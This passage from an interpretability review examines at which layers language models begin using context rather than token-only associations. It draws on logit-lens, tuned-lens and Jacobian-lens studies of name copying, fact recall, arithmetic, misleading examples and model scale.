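At the second "John", some of these heads detect that the name has occurred before. Four heads in layers 8 and 9 of 12 carry this information to the final position. There, it makes three "name mover" heads in layers 10 and 11 attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy whichever name they attend to.

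The heads in layers 8 and 9 mainly write the location of the first "John" and, less importantly, the name itself. Neither points towards "Mary", so a lens at layer 9 could show no trace of the answer even though the final position already holds the information the name movers use to find it.

Two heads in layers 11 and 12 instead lower the logit of the name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the preference for "Mary" fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

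The model preferred "Mary" to "John" in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, but the average probability of the right name was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy in a rerun of the task on the same model, presumably because the right name had to be the most probable of all tokens. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, list the top four predictions for a nearly identical sentence as "Mary", "them", "the" and "John". Context puts the right name first, but "them" and "the", which are natural after "to" in almost any text, remain close behind.

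### Recalling a fact

In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the last word gives very little information about the answer, "Apple". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how such answers reach the last position in GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). They blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier positions, in nine neighbouring layers at a time for GPT-2 XL and five for GPT-J, and measured how much the answer's probability dropped.

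Blocking the subject, "Beats Music", lowered the probability by up to 60%, with the greatest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the greatest effect in somewhat earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive the relation ("is owned by") first and the subject later. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that some information may have arrived before the blocked layers, so the experiment locates the important transfers but doesn't rule out earlier ones.

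By the time of the transfer, the state at the subject's last token contains much more than the subject's name. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in the readout there include "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Across subjects, close to half of the top 50 tokens were related to the subject, judging by Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Removing the outputs of ten early MLPs at this position cut that share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

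Attention heads then extract the fact that the prompt asks for. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention layer's output at the last position had the model's final answer as its top token. At the subject's position, the same answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so the heads didn't just pass on the highest-ranked tokens there. Someone who looked only at the last position would see "Apple" appear late and could miss the early processing at "Music".

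Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated such interventions on 17 models. Early MLPs again mattered most in GPT and LLaMA models, but early attention mattered more in models based on Qwen. Restoring early attention outputs in a Qwen model helped a lot, but corrupting them did little harm. Choe and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to a weakness of the corruption method, and removing the outputs altogether supported the restoration result.

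Gupta and colleagues found that the depth also depends on which part of the answer comes next. In Pythia-6.9B, one-token answers first became the tuned lens's top prediction at about layer 15. For three-token answers, the averages were about layer 27 for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third. Later tokens may appear at earlier layers because the preceding tokens make them easier to guess. Once the text reads "New York", for example, "City" is a good guess whatever the question was. However, the averages for the three tokens come from partly different questions and include only correct answers.

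A prompt can also contradict a fact that the model remembers. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that, in every model family it covers, the logit lens clearly separated the remembered answer from the one in the prompt only in the second half of the network. How often the model gave each answer could shift by tens of percentage points with the wording of the question or with irrelevant filler text.

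### Late answers in arithmetic

With names and facts, important steps happen well before the answer appears in the readout, but in arithmetic, a late readout may reflect late computation. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) tested a 32-layer model on 1,000 sums of three-digit numbers. The correct answer first became the logit lens's top prediction between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 28, but trained classifiers could already read features of the calculation at layers 14 to 18. The gap of about ten layers could be a delay in the lens, or the classifiers could have detected parts of the calculation that the model had not yet combined.

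In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) intervened to suppress input-specific computation in the initial layers, let information reach the last position only in a few middle layers, and leave all remaining computation to that position. Accuracy stayed high on a wide variety of mental arithmetic problems. Late computation at the last position is therefore enough for these problems, although a model without these restrictions might still start computing earlier.

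### Following examples in the prompt

A prompt can define a task by giving several example questions with answers before the real question. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) studied what happens when the example answers are systematically wrong. In a task about the tone of sentences, for instance, every negative sentence might be labeled "positive" and every positive one "negative". A model that follows this pattern will answer the real question incorrectly.

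Accuracy at each layer was measured with the logit lens and adjusted for any general bias towards one label. In GPT-J, correct and incorrect examples led to similar accuracy up to layers 13 to 14 of 28 in nearly all of the 14 datasets. After that, accuracy fell with incorrect examples, while with correct ones it tended to keep rising. This split came at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B, both of which have 32 layers.

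Halawi and colleagues then removed parts of GPT-J after layer 16. The table gives the average accuracy over the datasets.

| Removed after layer 16 | Incorrect examples | Correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| MLPs | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% |

In GPT-J, late attention accounts for nearly all of the damage from incorrect examples. Some of the heads responsible resemble induction heads, because they attend to the wrong labels of similar examples and copy them. In GPT-NeoX-20B, however, removing the late heads changed accuracy with incorrect examples only slightly, from 45.2% to 44.4%.

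The good early answers come from the context, not from the token-only route. These prompts end in much the same words whatever the question, so even a moderately accurate answer at layer 13 must use the sentence being classified. The split marks the layer where the example labels, which are also part of the context, begin to outweigh that sentence.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) also found a late effect in a newer model, Gemma-2 9B, which has 42 layers. The prompts contained 16 examples of addition in which every result was one too high, such as "1+1=3". The logit-lens curves for these prompts diverged notably from those for ordinary sums after layer 25, and the ordinary result's lead over the altered one dropped sharply after layer 38. The model apparently performs normal addition first and adds the extra one later. Following the examples is correct in this task, so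 late attention to examples isn't harmful in itself.

Examples also indicate what form the answer should take. Gupta and colleagues found that the valid options, such as the letters A to D, reach the top of the tuned lens's list within the first half of the network, and that the model chooses between them in the second half. They checked this without a lens by copying the final position's state from a question about tone into a multiple-choice question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when they copied an early state, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied a late one. For states copied up to about the middle of the network, later layers could evidently still recover the right options from the rest of the prompt.

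### The depths side by side

Two of these studies use Pythia-6.9B, so some of the comparison is within one model. The percentages in the table show how far up the network each layer is.

| Task | Model and number of layers | What marks the layer | Layer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiners | Pythia-6.9B, 32 | First tops tuned lens | 5 (16%) | Gupta and colleagues |
| Misleading examples | Pythia-6.9B, 32 | Half of final accuracy gap, logit lens | 9 (28%) | Halawi and colleagues |
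| One-token facts | Pythia-6.9B, 32 | First tops tuned lens | 15 (47%) | Gupta and colleagues |
| First token of three-token facts | Pythia-6.9B, 32 | First tops tuned lens | 27 (84%) | Gupta and colleagues |
| Altered addition | Gemma-2 9B, 42 | Logit-lens curves diverge | 25 (60%) | *Function Induction and Task Generalization* |
| Name copying | GPT-2 small, 12 | Heads write the name | 10–11 (83–92%) | Wang and colleagues |

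The effect of misleading examples may appear surprisingly early because of how researchers measure it. Halawi and colleagues record when the examples start to make a clear difference, while Gupta and colleagues record when one particular token ranks above every other token in the vocabulary. Such events can be far apart. In Gemma-2, 13 layers separate the first clear divergence from the sharp drop. A statement that context takes effect at 30% or 90% of a model's depth therefore means little unless it specifies the event.

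### When the two routes compete

In the sentence about the drink, "to" makes "the" likely, while the earlier text makes "Mary" likely. Chen, Bruna and Bietti created an artificial task with the same conflict. Each text is a string of characters in which a trigger character appears several times. Half the time, the character after the trigger is a target that varies from text to text, and otherwise it is a noise character that is the same in every text. The text ends with the trigger, and the model has to predict the next character. A bigram table can learn that the noise character often follows the trigger, but finding the target requires looking back through the text.

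A two-layer transformer learned to predict the noise before it learned to find the target. After training, it gave the noise a probability of about one half, which is the correct value. When Chen, Bruna and Bietti removed the second layer's MLP, the probability of the target rose to about 0.98. The second layer's attention focused on earlier places where the target followed the trigger and avoided those where the noise did. In this small model, the MLP had learned to predict the noise after the trigger, while attention had learned to look up the target in the earlier text.

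They derive part of this division from the first step of training in a simpler model, with one attention layer and a linear map in place of the MLP. Let $\alpha$ be the share of noise after the trigger, $N$ the number of ordinary characters and $\eta$ the learning rate, here the same for both parts. With enough data, the first step gives the noise a lead in logits over the best other character of approximately

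$$\eta\,\alpha \;\text{ from the MLP}, \qquad \frac{\eta\,\alpha}{N} \;\text{ from attention}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $N = 65$, the MLP's contribution is 65 times as large. At this stage, attention still spreads evenly over the text, which limits what it can learn about the trigger. Once the MLP predicts the noise, the gradient directs attention towards the positions that reveal the target. A model without MLPs stored both kinds of knowledge in its attention weights, so the split between MLP and attention isn't inevitable.

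#### Trimming the MLPs of real models

Chen, Bruna and Bietti looked for the same division in Pythia-1B by replacing an MLP weight matrix with an approximation that keeps only its strongest directions. The table shows how this changed the model's predictions after "Madrid is located in".

| | "the" | "Spain" | "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.499 | 0.079 | 0.069 |
| Trimmed model | 0.027 | 0.300 | 0.002 |

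In 100 name-copying sentences, trimming raised the ratio of the right name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3 at an intermediate stage of training. But "the" isn't an error in the Madrid example, since the full model continues with "the north of Spain". Trimming mainly shifted the preference from one acceptable continuation to another.

Trimming had mixed results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With one worked example in the prompt, it raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1%. With eight examples, it lowered Phi-3's accuracy from 82.7% to 82.3% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 56.0% to 53.8%. These drops suggest that the trimmed weights held more than unwanted word pairs.

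Trimming also does not isolate the token-only route. In earlier work, trimming helped most in fairly deep layers, where an MLP's input already contains plenty of context. A deep MLP may promote "the" because the whole phrase describes a location, not just because the current token is "in".

#### Generic words in the last layers

The deep-layer results suggest that pressure towards generic words isn't confined to early layers. In Balogh's example from the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, the state before the MLP already predicts "moon" after "In 1969, astronauts landed on the". Five of the MLP's neurons push towards common tokens such as "the" and "and", and adding their output alone shifts the prediction to "the". Adding the remaining neurons' output restores "moon". Ten of 12 prompts followed this pattern. A readout taken partway through this MLP would look like a return to a context-free guess.

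An instruction can also override an association very late in the network. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested a 28-layer model with instructions not to use a word that the prompt strongly suggested. In the logit lens, the word's probability stayed near zero up to layer 21 and then rose. It peaked around layer 25 and fell when the model avoided the word, but kept rising when the model used it. Both the association and the instruction could come from earlier text, so the reversal need not involve the token-only route.

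#### Counting letters

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, interpret their results as showing that a correct answer is overridden in the last layers. They asked Qwen, Llama and Gemma models how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answers were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, and the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Yet linear classifiers could recover the count from the state at the word's last token with more than 80% accuracy at most layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the classifiers were less accurate at the final position, where the model makes its prediction.

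For questions the models got wrong, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to track the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and correct answers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention widened this gap by about 9 percentage points and its MLP by another 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all the late change came from the last MLP, which added about 7.5 points. They conclude that models often compute the correct count and that late components then suppress it.

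The gap between the chosen answer and the correct one can widen without the correct answer being suppressed. If the correct answer's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.20 while the chosen answer's rises from 0.10 to 0.40, the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.20. Yet the correct answer has become four times as likely, and the chosen answer is still twice as likely as the correct one. The gap also has to end up positive because the sample contains only wrong answers.

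Activation patching gives more direct evidence. Datta and colleagues copied the output of one last-layer head in Qwen2.5-3B from prompts where the model favoured the correct count into prompts with a different word or letter. This made the count from the original prompts less likely, so the head seems to suppress the correct answer. But the classifiers show only that the count can be recovered from the state, not that the model itself has counted the letters.

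The winning answer isn't a bigram prediction either. Qwen2.5-3B almost always answers "1", which isn't the most common word after "is". The model must have used the context to recognise that a small number should come next, but it fails to use the part that determines which number.

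## How the depth changes with model size and family

Nobody seems to have measured how the layer where context starts to change a readout varies across the sizes of one model family. If it is layer 8 in a 32-layer model, it might be layer 8, layer 16 or some other layer in a 64-layer model. Layer 8 would suggest that bringing in context takes a fixed number of steps, while layer 16, the same fraction of the depth, would suggest that deeper models take smaller steps. Researchers have measured several related quantities, but the results aren't all consistent.

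### Final outputs

The final predictions of larger models resemble bigram predictions less. Chang and Bergen measured the correlation between each full model's surprisals and those of a bigram table.

| Model | Correlation with bigrams |
|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.737 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.650 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.624 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.582 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.583 |

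The correlation falls with each increase in model size in Pythia, but in GPT-2 the whole drop comes between the small and medium models. A retrained copy of GPT-2 small had a correlation of 0.680. It differs from the original by 0.056, more than the 0.041 difference between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large, so training can matter as much as size.

These figures describe only the output, so they can't show the depth at which a model moves beyond bigram predictions. Suppose a small and a large model both make bigram predictions until halfway through their layers, and the large one then uses context better. Its output would correlate less with bigrams, even though both models moved beyond bigram predictions at the same relative depth. The roughly constant size of the bigram subnetworks doesn't show this depth either, because it is a count of weights and doesn't identify the layer where the change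 happens.

### Lens curves within one family

The best-controlled comparison of readouts comes from the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, which share an architecture, training data and code. Belrose and colleagues plotted perplexity against layer for each size. The tuned-lens curves varied less from model to model than the logit-lens curves, so the logit lens itself probably causes some of the differences it shows between sizes. They didn't mark where each curve falls below the perplexity of a bigram table, so the plots don't give the depth at which context becomes the main influence on the prediction.

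Even with exact numbers, the apparent effect of model size would depend on the marker used to measure depth. In an invented example, the loss of a 12-layer model's readouts falls in a straight line from 7 nats to 3, a 24-layer model's falls in a straight line from 7 to 2, and a bigram table scores 5. The smaller model reaches the table's loss at layer 6, or 50% of its depth, and the larger one reaches it between layers 9 and 10, or 40% of its depth. If the marker is instead half of each model's own total improvement, both models reach it at 50%. One could therefore use the same curves to argue either that larger models use context relatively earlier or that size makes no difference.

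A readout that clearly beats a good bigram table must be using context, but one that does worse may still be using context badly.

Larger models don't always have more layers. Pythia 410M has 24 layers and Pythia 1B has 16, so a trend across the Pythia sizes is not necessarily a trend across depths.

### Matching the layers of two models

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared a shallow and a deep model without using a lens. They took Qwen2.5 1.5B, with 28 layers, and Qwen2.5 14B, with 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map $f_{\ell m}$ to predict the large model's state at layer $m$ from the small model's state at layer $\ell$, and measured the relative error

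$$\frac{\lVert h_m^{\text{14B}} - f_{\ell m}(h_\ell^{\text{1.5B}})\rVert}{\lVert h_m^{\text{14B}}\rVert}.$$

Layers at the same relative depth in the small and large models matched best. Layer 7 of the small model, a quarter of the way up, would correspond to roughly layer 12 of the large one. Csordás, Manning and Potts conclude that the deeper model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers.

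This supports a constant fraction only loosely. In both models, the lowest states mostly encode the same current token and the highest states encode similar predictions. If the states in between change gradually, some diagonal pattern will appear. The maps also describe the whole state, and the small part of it that determines the readout could change at different depths.

#### What the later layers contribute

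Csordás and colleagues measured the size of each layer's addition relative to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school mathematics problems. The ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. Some decline is expected because the stream's norm grows as additions accumulate, but that gradual growth doesn't explain the sudden drop.

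Csordás and colleagues then skipped single layers. Skipping a layer in the second half barely affected the computation at later positions, but it changed the prediction at the current position about as much as skipping an early layer did. The logit lens also started to approach the final output at about the midpoint. They infer that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half refines the current prediction.

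Late layers can still bring in context from earlier positions. In GPT-2 small, the name-mover heads fetch the decisive name in layers 10 and 11 of 12. The experiment on later positions doesn't rule this out, because it tests only what a late layer supplies to those positions, not what it fetches from earlier ones.

Csordás and colleagues also found that the first layer's addition is nearly orthogonal to the existing state. They suggested that this layer mainly integrates context from neighbouring tokens. But an MLP that computes something new from the current token alone could also produce a nearly orthogonal addition.

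### Where readouts settle in Qwen2.5

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, used some of these measurements to identify three layers in each of four sizes of Qwen2.5. The first is the layer where additions, on average, stop cancelling the existing state and start reinforcing it. The other two are identified with the logit lens. One is where the KL divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum, and the other is where the overlap between the top five tokens and the final top five first exceeds 0.3.

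The table gives the results for the instruction-tuned models on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. (Among the base models, the two small ones are specialised mathematics versions and the two large ones are not, so they make a poorer comparison.)

| Model | Layers | Additions reinforce | KL below half | Overlap above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16 (61%) | 21 (79%) | 23 (86%) |
| 7B | 28 | 17 (64%) | 25 (93%) | 26 (96%) |
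| 14B | 48 | 27 (58%) | 40 (85%) | 45 (96%) |
| 32B | 64 | 43 (69%) | 60 (95%) | 61 (97%) |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the markers occur at a stable fraction of depth as models grow. That is a fair summary of the first marker, but the two readout markers, which are more relevant here, tend to occur at a later fraction of depth in larger models. They call this a mild trend.

The 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers, so the number of layers can't explain why the larger one settles later. Size might explain it, but so might tied embeddings, which only the 1.5B model has. Tying affects what the direct path contributes and could change how well the logit lens reads intermediate states.

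All three markers can also be fragile. For a 1.5B model that DeepSeek trained to write out long chains of reasoning, the KL marker was at layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 24 on competition mathematics and layer 1 on school mathematics. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit-lens markers are somewhat unstable. The markers show when a readout gets close to the final output, which may be long after it has stopped being a bigram prediction.

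In most models, the markers moved little between easy and hard datasets. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the large differences between individual tasks, since an average over whole texts gives little weight to the few tokens that contain an answer.

### Jacobian lenses on open models

Researchers outside Anthropic have since fitted the Jacobian lens to many open models. The most direct layer-by-layer comparison comes from *JLence*, a personal code repository with results for two Qwen2.5 and two Gemma 2 models. One prompt is about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and it ends in "is the city of". The table shows the depth at which "Paris" became prominent in each model.

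| Model | Layers | Jacobian lens | Logit lens uninformative until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | Ranks 2–4 at layers 7–13 | about layer 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Ranks 11–61 at layers 8–10 | about layer 22 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | Rank about 89 at layers 7–8 | about layer 18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | Top of the list by layer 25 | layer 31 |

In the first three models, readable content begins between a quarter and a third of the way up with the Jacobian lens, and at around 70% to 80% with the logit lens. Among these models, the depth depends more on the lens than on the model. The 60% for Gemma-2-9B is the depth at which "Paris" ranked first, which is a stricter condition, so it doesn't mean that readable content appeared later in that model.

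A bigram table would hardly favour "Paris" after "of", so the early readouts probably reflect context, but it is less clear that they reflect the mention of the Eiffel Tower. The words "capital", "country" and "city" might be enough to produce a list of well-known cities, and the middle layers also showed "Rome" and "Venice". Repeating the prompt with a landmark in another country would test whether the landmark affects the early readouts.

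The repository also reports how often each lens's top token matched the model's own prediction. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens matched or beat the Jacobian lens. In the 7B model, the Jacobian lens was ahead, with 0.107 against 0.027 at layer 19. Tied embeddings alone can't explain the reversal, because Gemma-2-9B also has them and the Jacobian lens was ahead in its middle layers. Size alone probably doesn't explain it either, since the logit lens was mostly ahead in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

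#### The same fractions in different models

*RepBench* (2026) fitted Jacobian lenses at 25%, 50% and 75% of the depth of four models and tested how well the readouts detected 94 targets derived from benchmarks. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.624 | 0.661 | 0.687 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.536 | 0.606 | 0.658 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.520 | 0.627 | 0.617 |
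| Gemma-4-31B | 0.543 | 0.556 | 0.625 |

Within Gemma 4, the larger model needed three quarters of its depth to reach the score that the smaller one reached at half. Llama-3.1-8B scored almost as high at a quarter of its depth, while Gemma-2-9B, which is similar in size, was close to chance at the same fraction of its depth. These differences suggest that the required depth is not a constant fraction across models. However, the test measures whether a readout separates benchmark targets, and a next-token prediction could become contextual at a different depth.

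Some research assumes a constant fraction of the depth. *U-Space* (2026), which studies uncertainty in Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models, fixed its readout layer in advance at two thirds of the depth (layer 40 of 60, 42 of 64 and 27 of 40). This convention is sensible for reading uncertainty, but it is not evidence of where contextual readouts begin.

#### How the fit affects the apparent onset

Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, note that the change from noisy to readable layers is more gradual in some models, and that examining only some of the layers makes the change look sharper than it is.

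The amount of text used to fit a lens can also shift the apparent onset. *JLence* reports that averaging over a small corpus left the shallow layers noisy and that a larger sample of Wikipedia visibly improved them. In *jspace lenses*, solarkyle released lenses for several Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6-27B, each fitted on only 75 to 100 prompts, compared with 1,000 for the original. A late onset in one of these lenses could partly reflect a rough fit.

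Ostrow and colleagues found another difference that might depend on size. The strength and consistency of the lens directions fell off much faster down the ranking in Qwen3-14B, the largest of the four models they measured, than in the other three. If larger models do have fewer directions that the lens detects well, their early readouts could look emptier even if their states contain no less. They did not analyse the effect of scale, and four models from different families could not show whether size caused the difference.

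### Separating size from everything else

Several other properties change along with size, or between families, and can shift a readout.

A bigram table depends on how the tokenizer splits text, because a longer token carries more information about what comes next. Vocabulary size also affects how to interpret a rank. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which applies the lens to Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, counts a word as present if it ranks in the top 100. That is the top 0.08% of a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and the top 0.04% of one with 262,144.

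**Normalization.** OPT 350M normalizes the residual stream itself after each addition, which these lenses aren't designed for, so Belrose and colleagues left it out of their comparison. Gemma 2 compresses its logits with the function $30\tanh(x/30)$, which changes the tokens' probabilities, and therefore KL divergence, but not their ranks.

In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues found that answers that settled later in training also tended to settle in later layers. The rank correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.66 across 11 tasks when measured with the tuned lens, though two were negative with the logit lens. Longer training might therefore add predictions that settle in late layers, which would raise the average depth without any change in model size.

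Further training can also create a mismatch between model and lens. *Silent Dissent* refitted the lens for an instruction-tuned Gemma model because the available one had been fitted to the base model. The mismatch may be small, however. A tuned lens that Belrose and colleagues trained on LLaMA 13B worked about as well on conversations with Vicuna 13B, the chat version of LLaMA, as a lens trained on Vicuna.

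The next table shows how far each comparison controls for these properties.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia outputs, Chang and Bergen | Data, tokenizer, architecture | Measures no intermediate layer |
| Pythia lens curves, Belrose and colleagues | Data, architecture, type of lens | Has no bigram baseline |
| Qwen2.5 layer maps, Csordás and colleagues | Tokenizer, type of normalization | Only the smaller model has tied embeddings |
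| Qwen2.5 settling layers, Hu and colleagues | Tokenizer, type of normalization, lens | Only the smallest model has tied embeddings |
| Gemma 4 at fixed fractions, *RepBench* | Family, type of lens | Measures benchmark targets |
| Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, *JLence* | Prompt, lens code | Tokenizer, normalization and training all differ |

The Pythia models come closest to isolating the effect of size, but they are small and old by current standards. Evidence for large current models is missing. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* provides fitted lenses for 36 open models, up to Llama 70B, but doesn't report where contextual readouts begin in any of them. Gurnee and colleagues give depths for Claude Sonnet 4.5 only as percentages, so nobody outside Anthropic can compare layer numbers. They also published no matching series for smaller and larger Claude models.

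A researcher could run a better experiment with existing lenses. For every model size in one family, they could place the same current tokens in different contexts and record both the first layer where the readouts differ and the first where they predict the next token better than a bigram table for that tokenizer. These may well be different layers, and their depths might not change in the same way as models grow.
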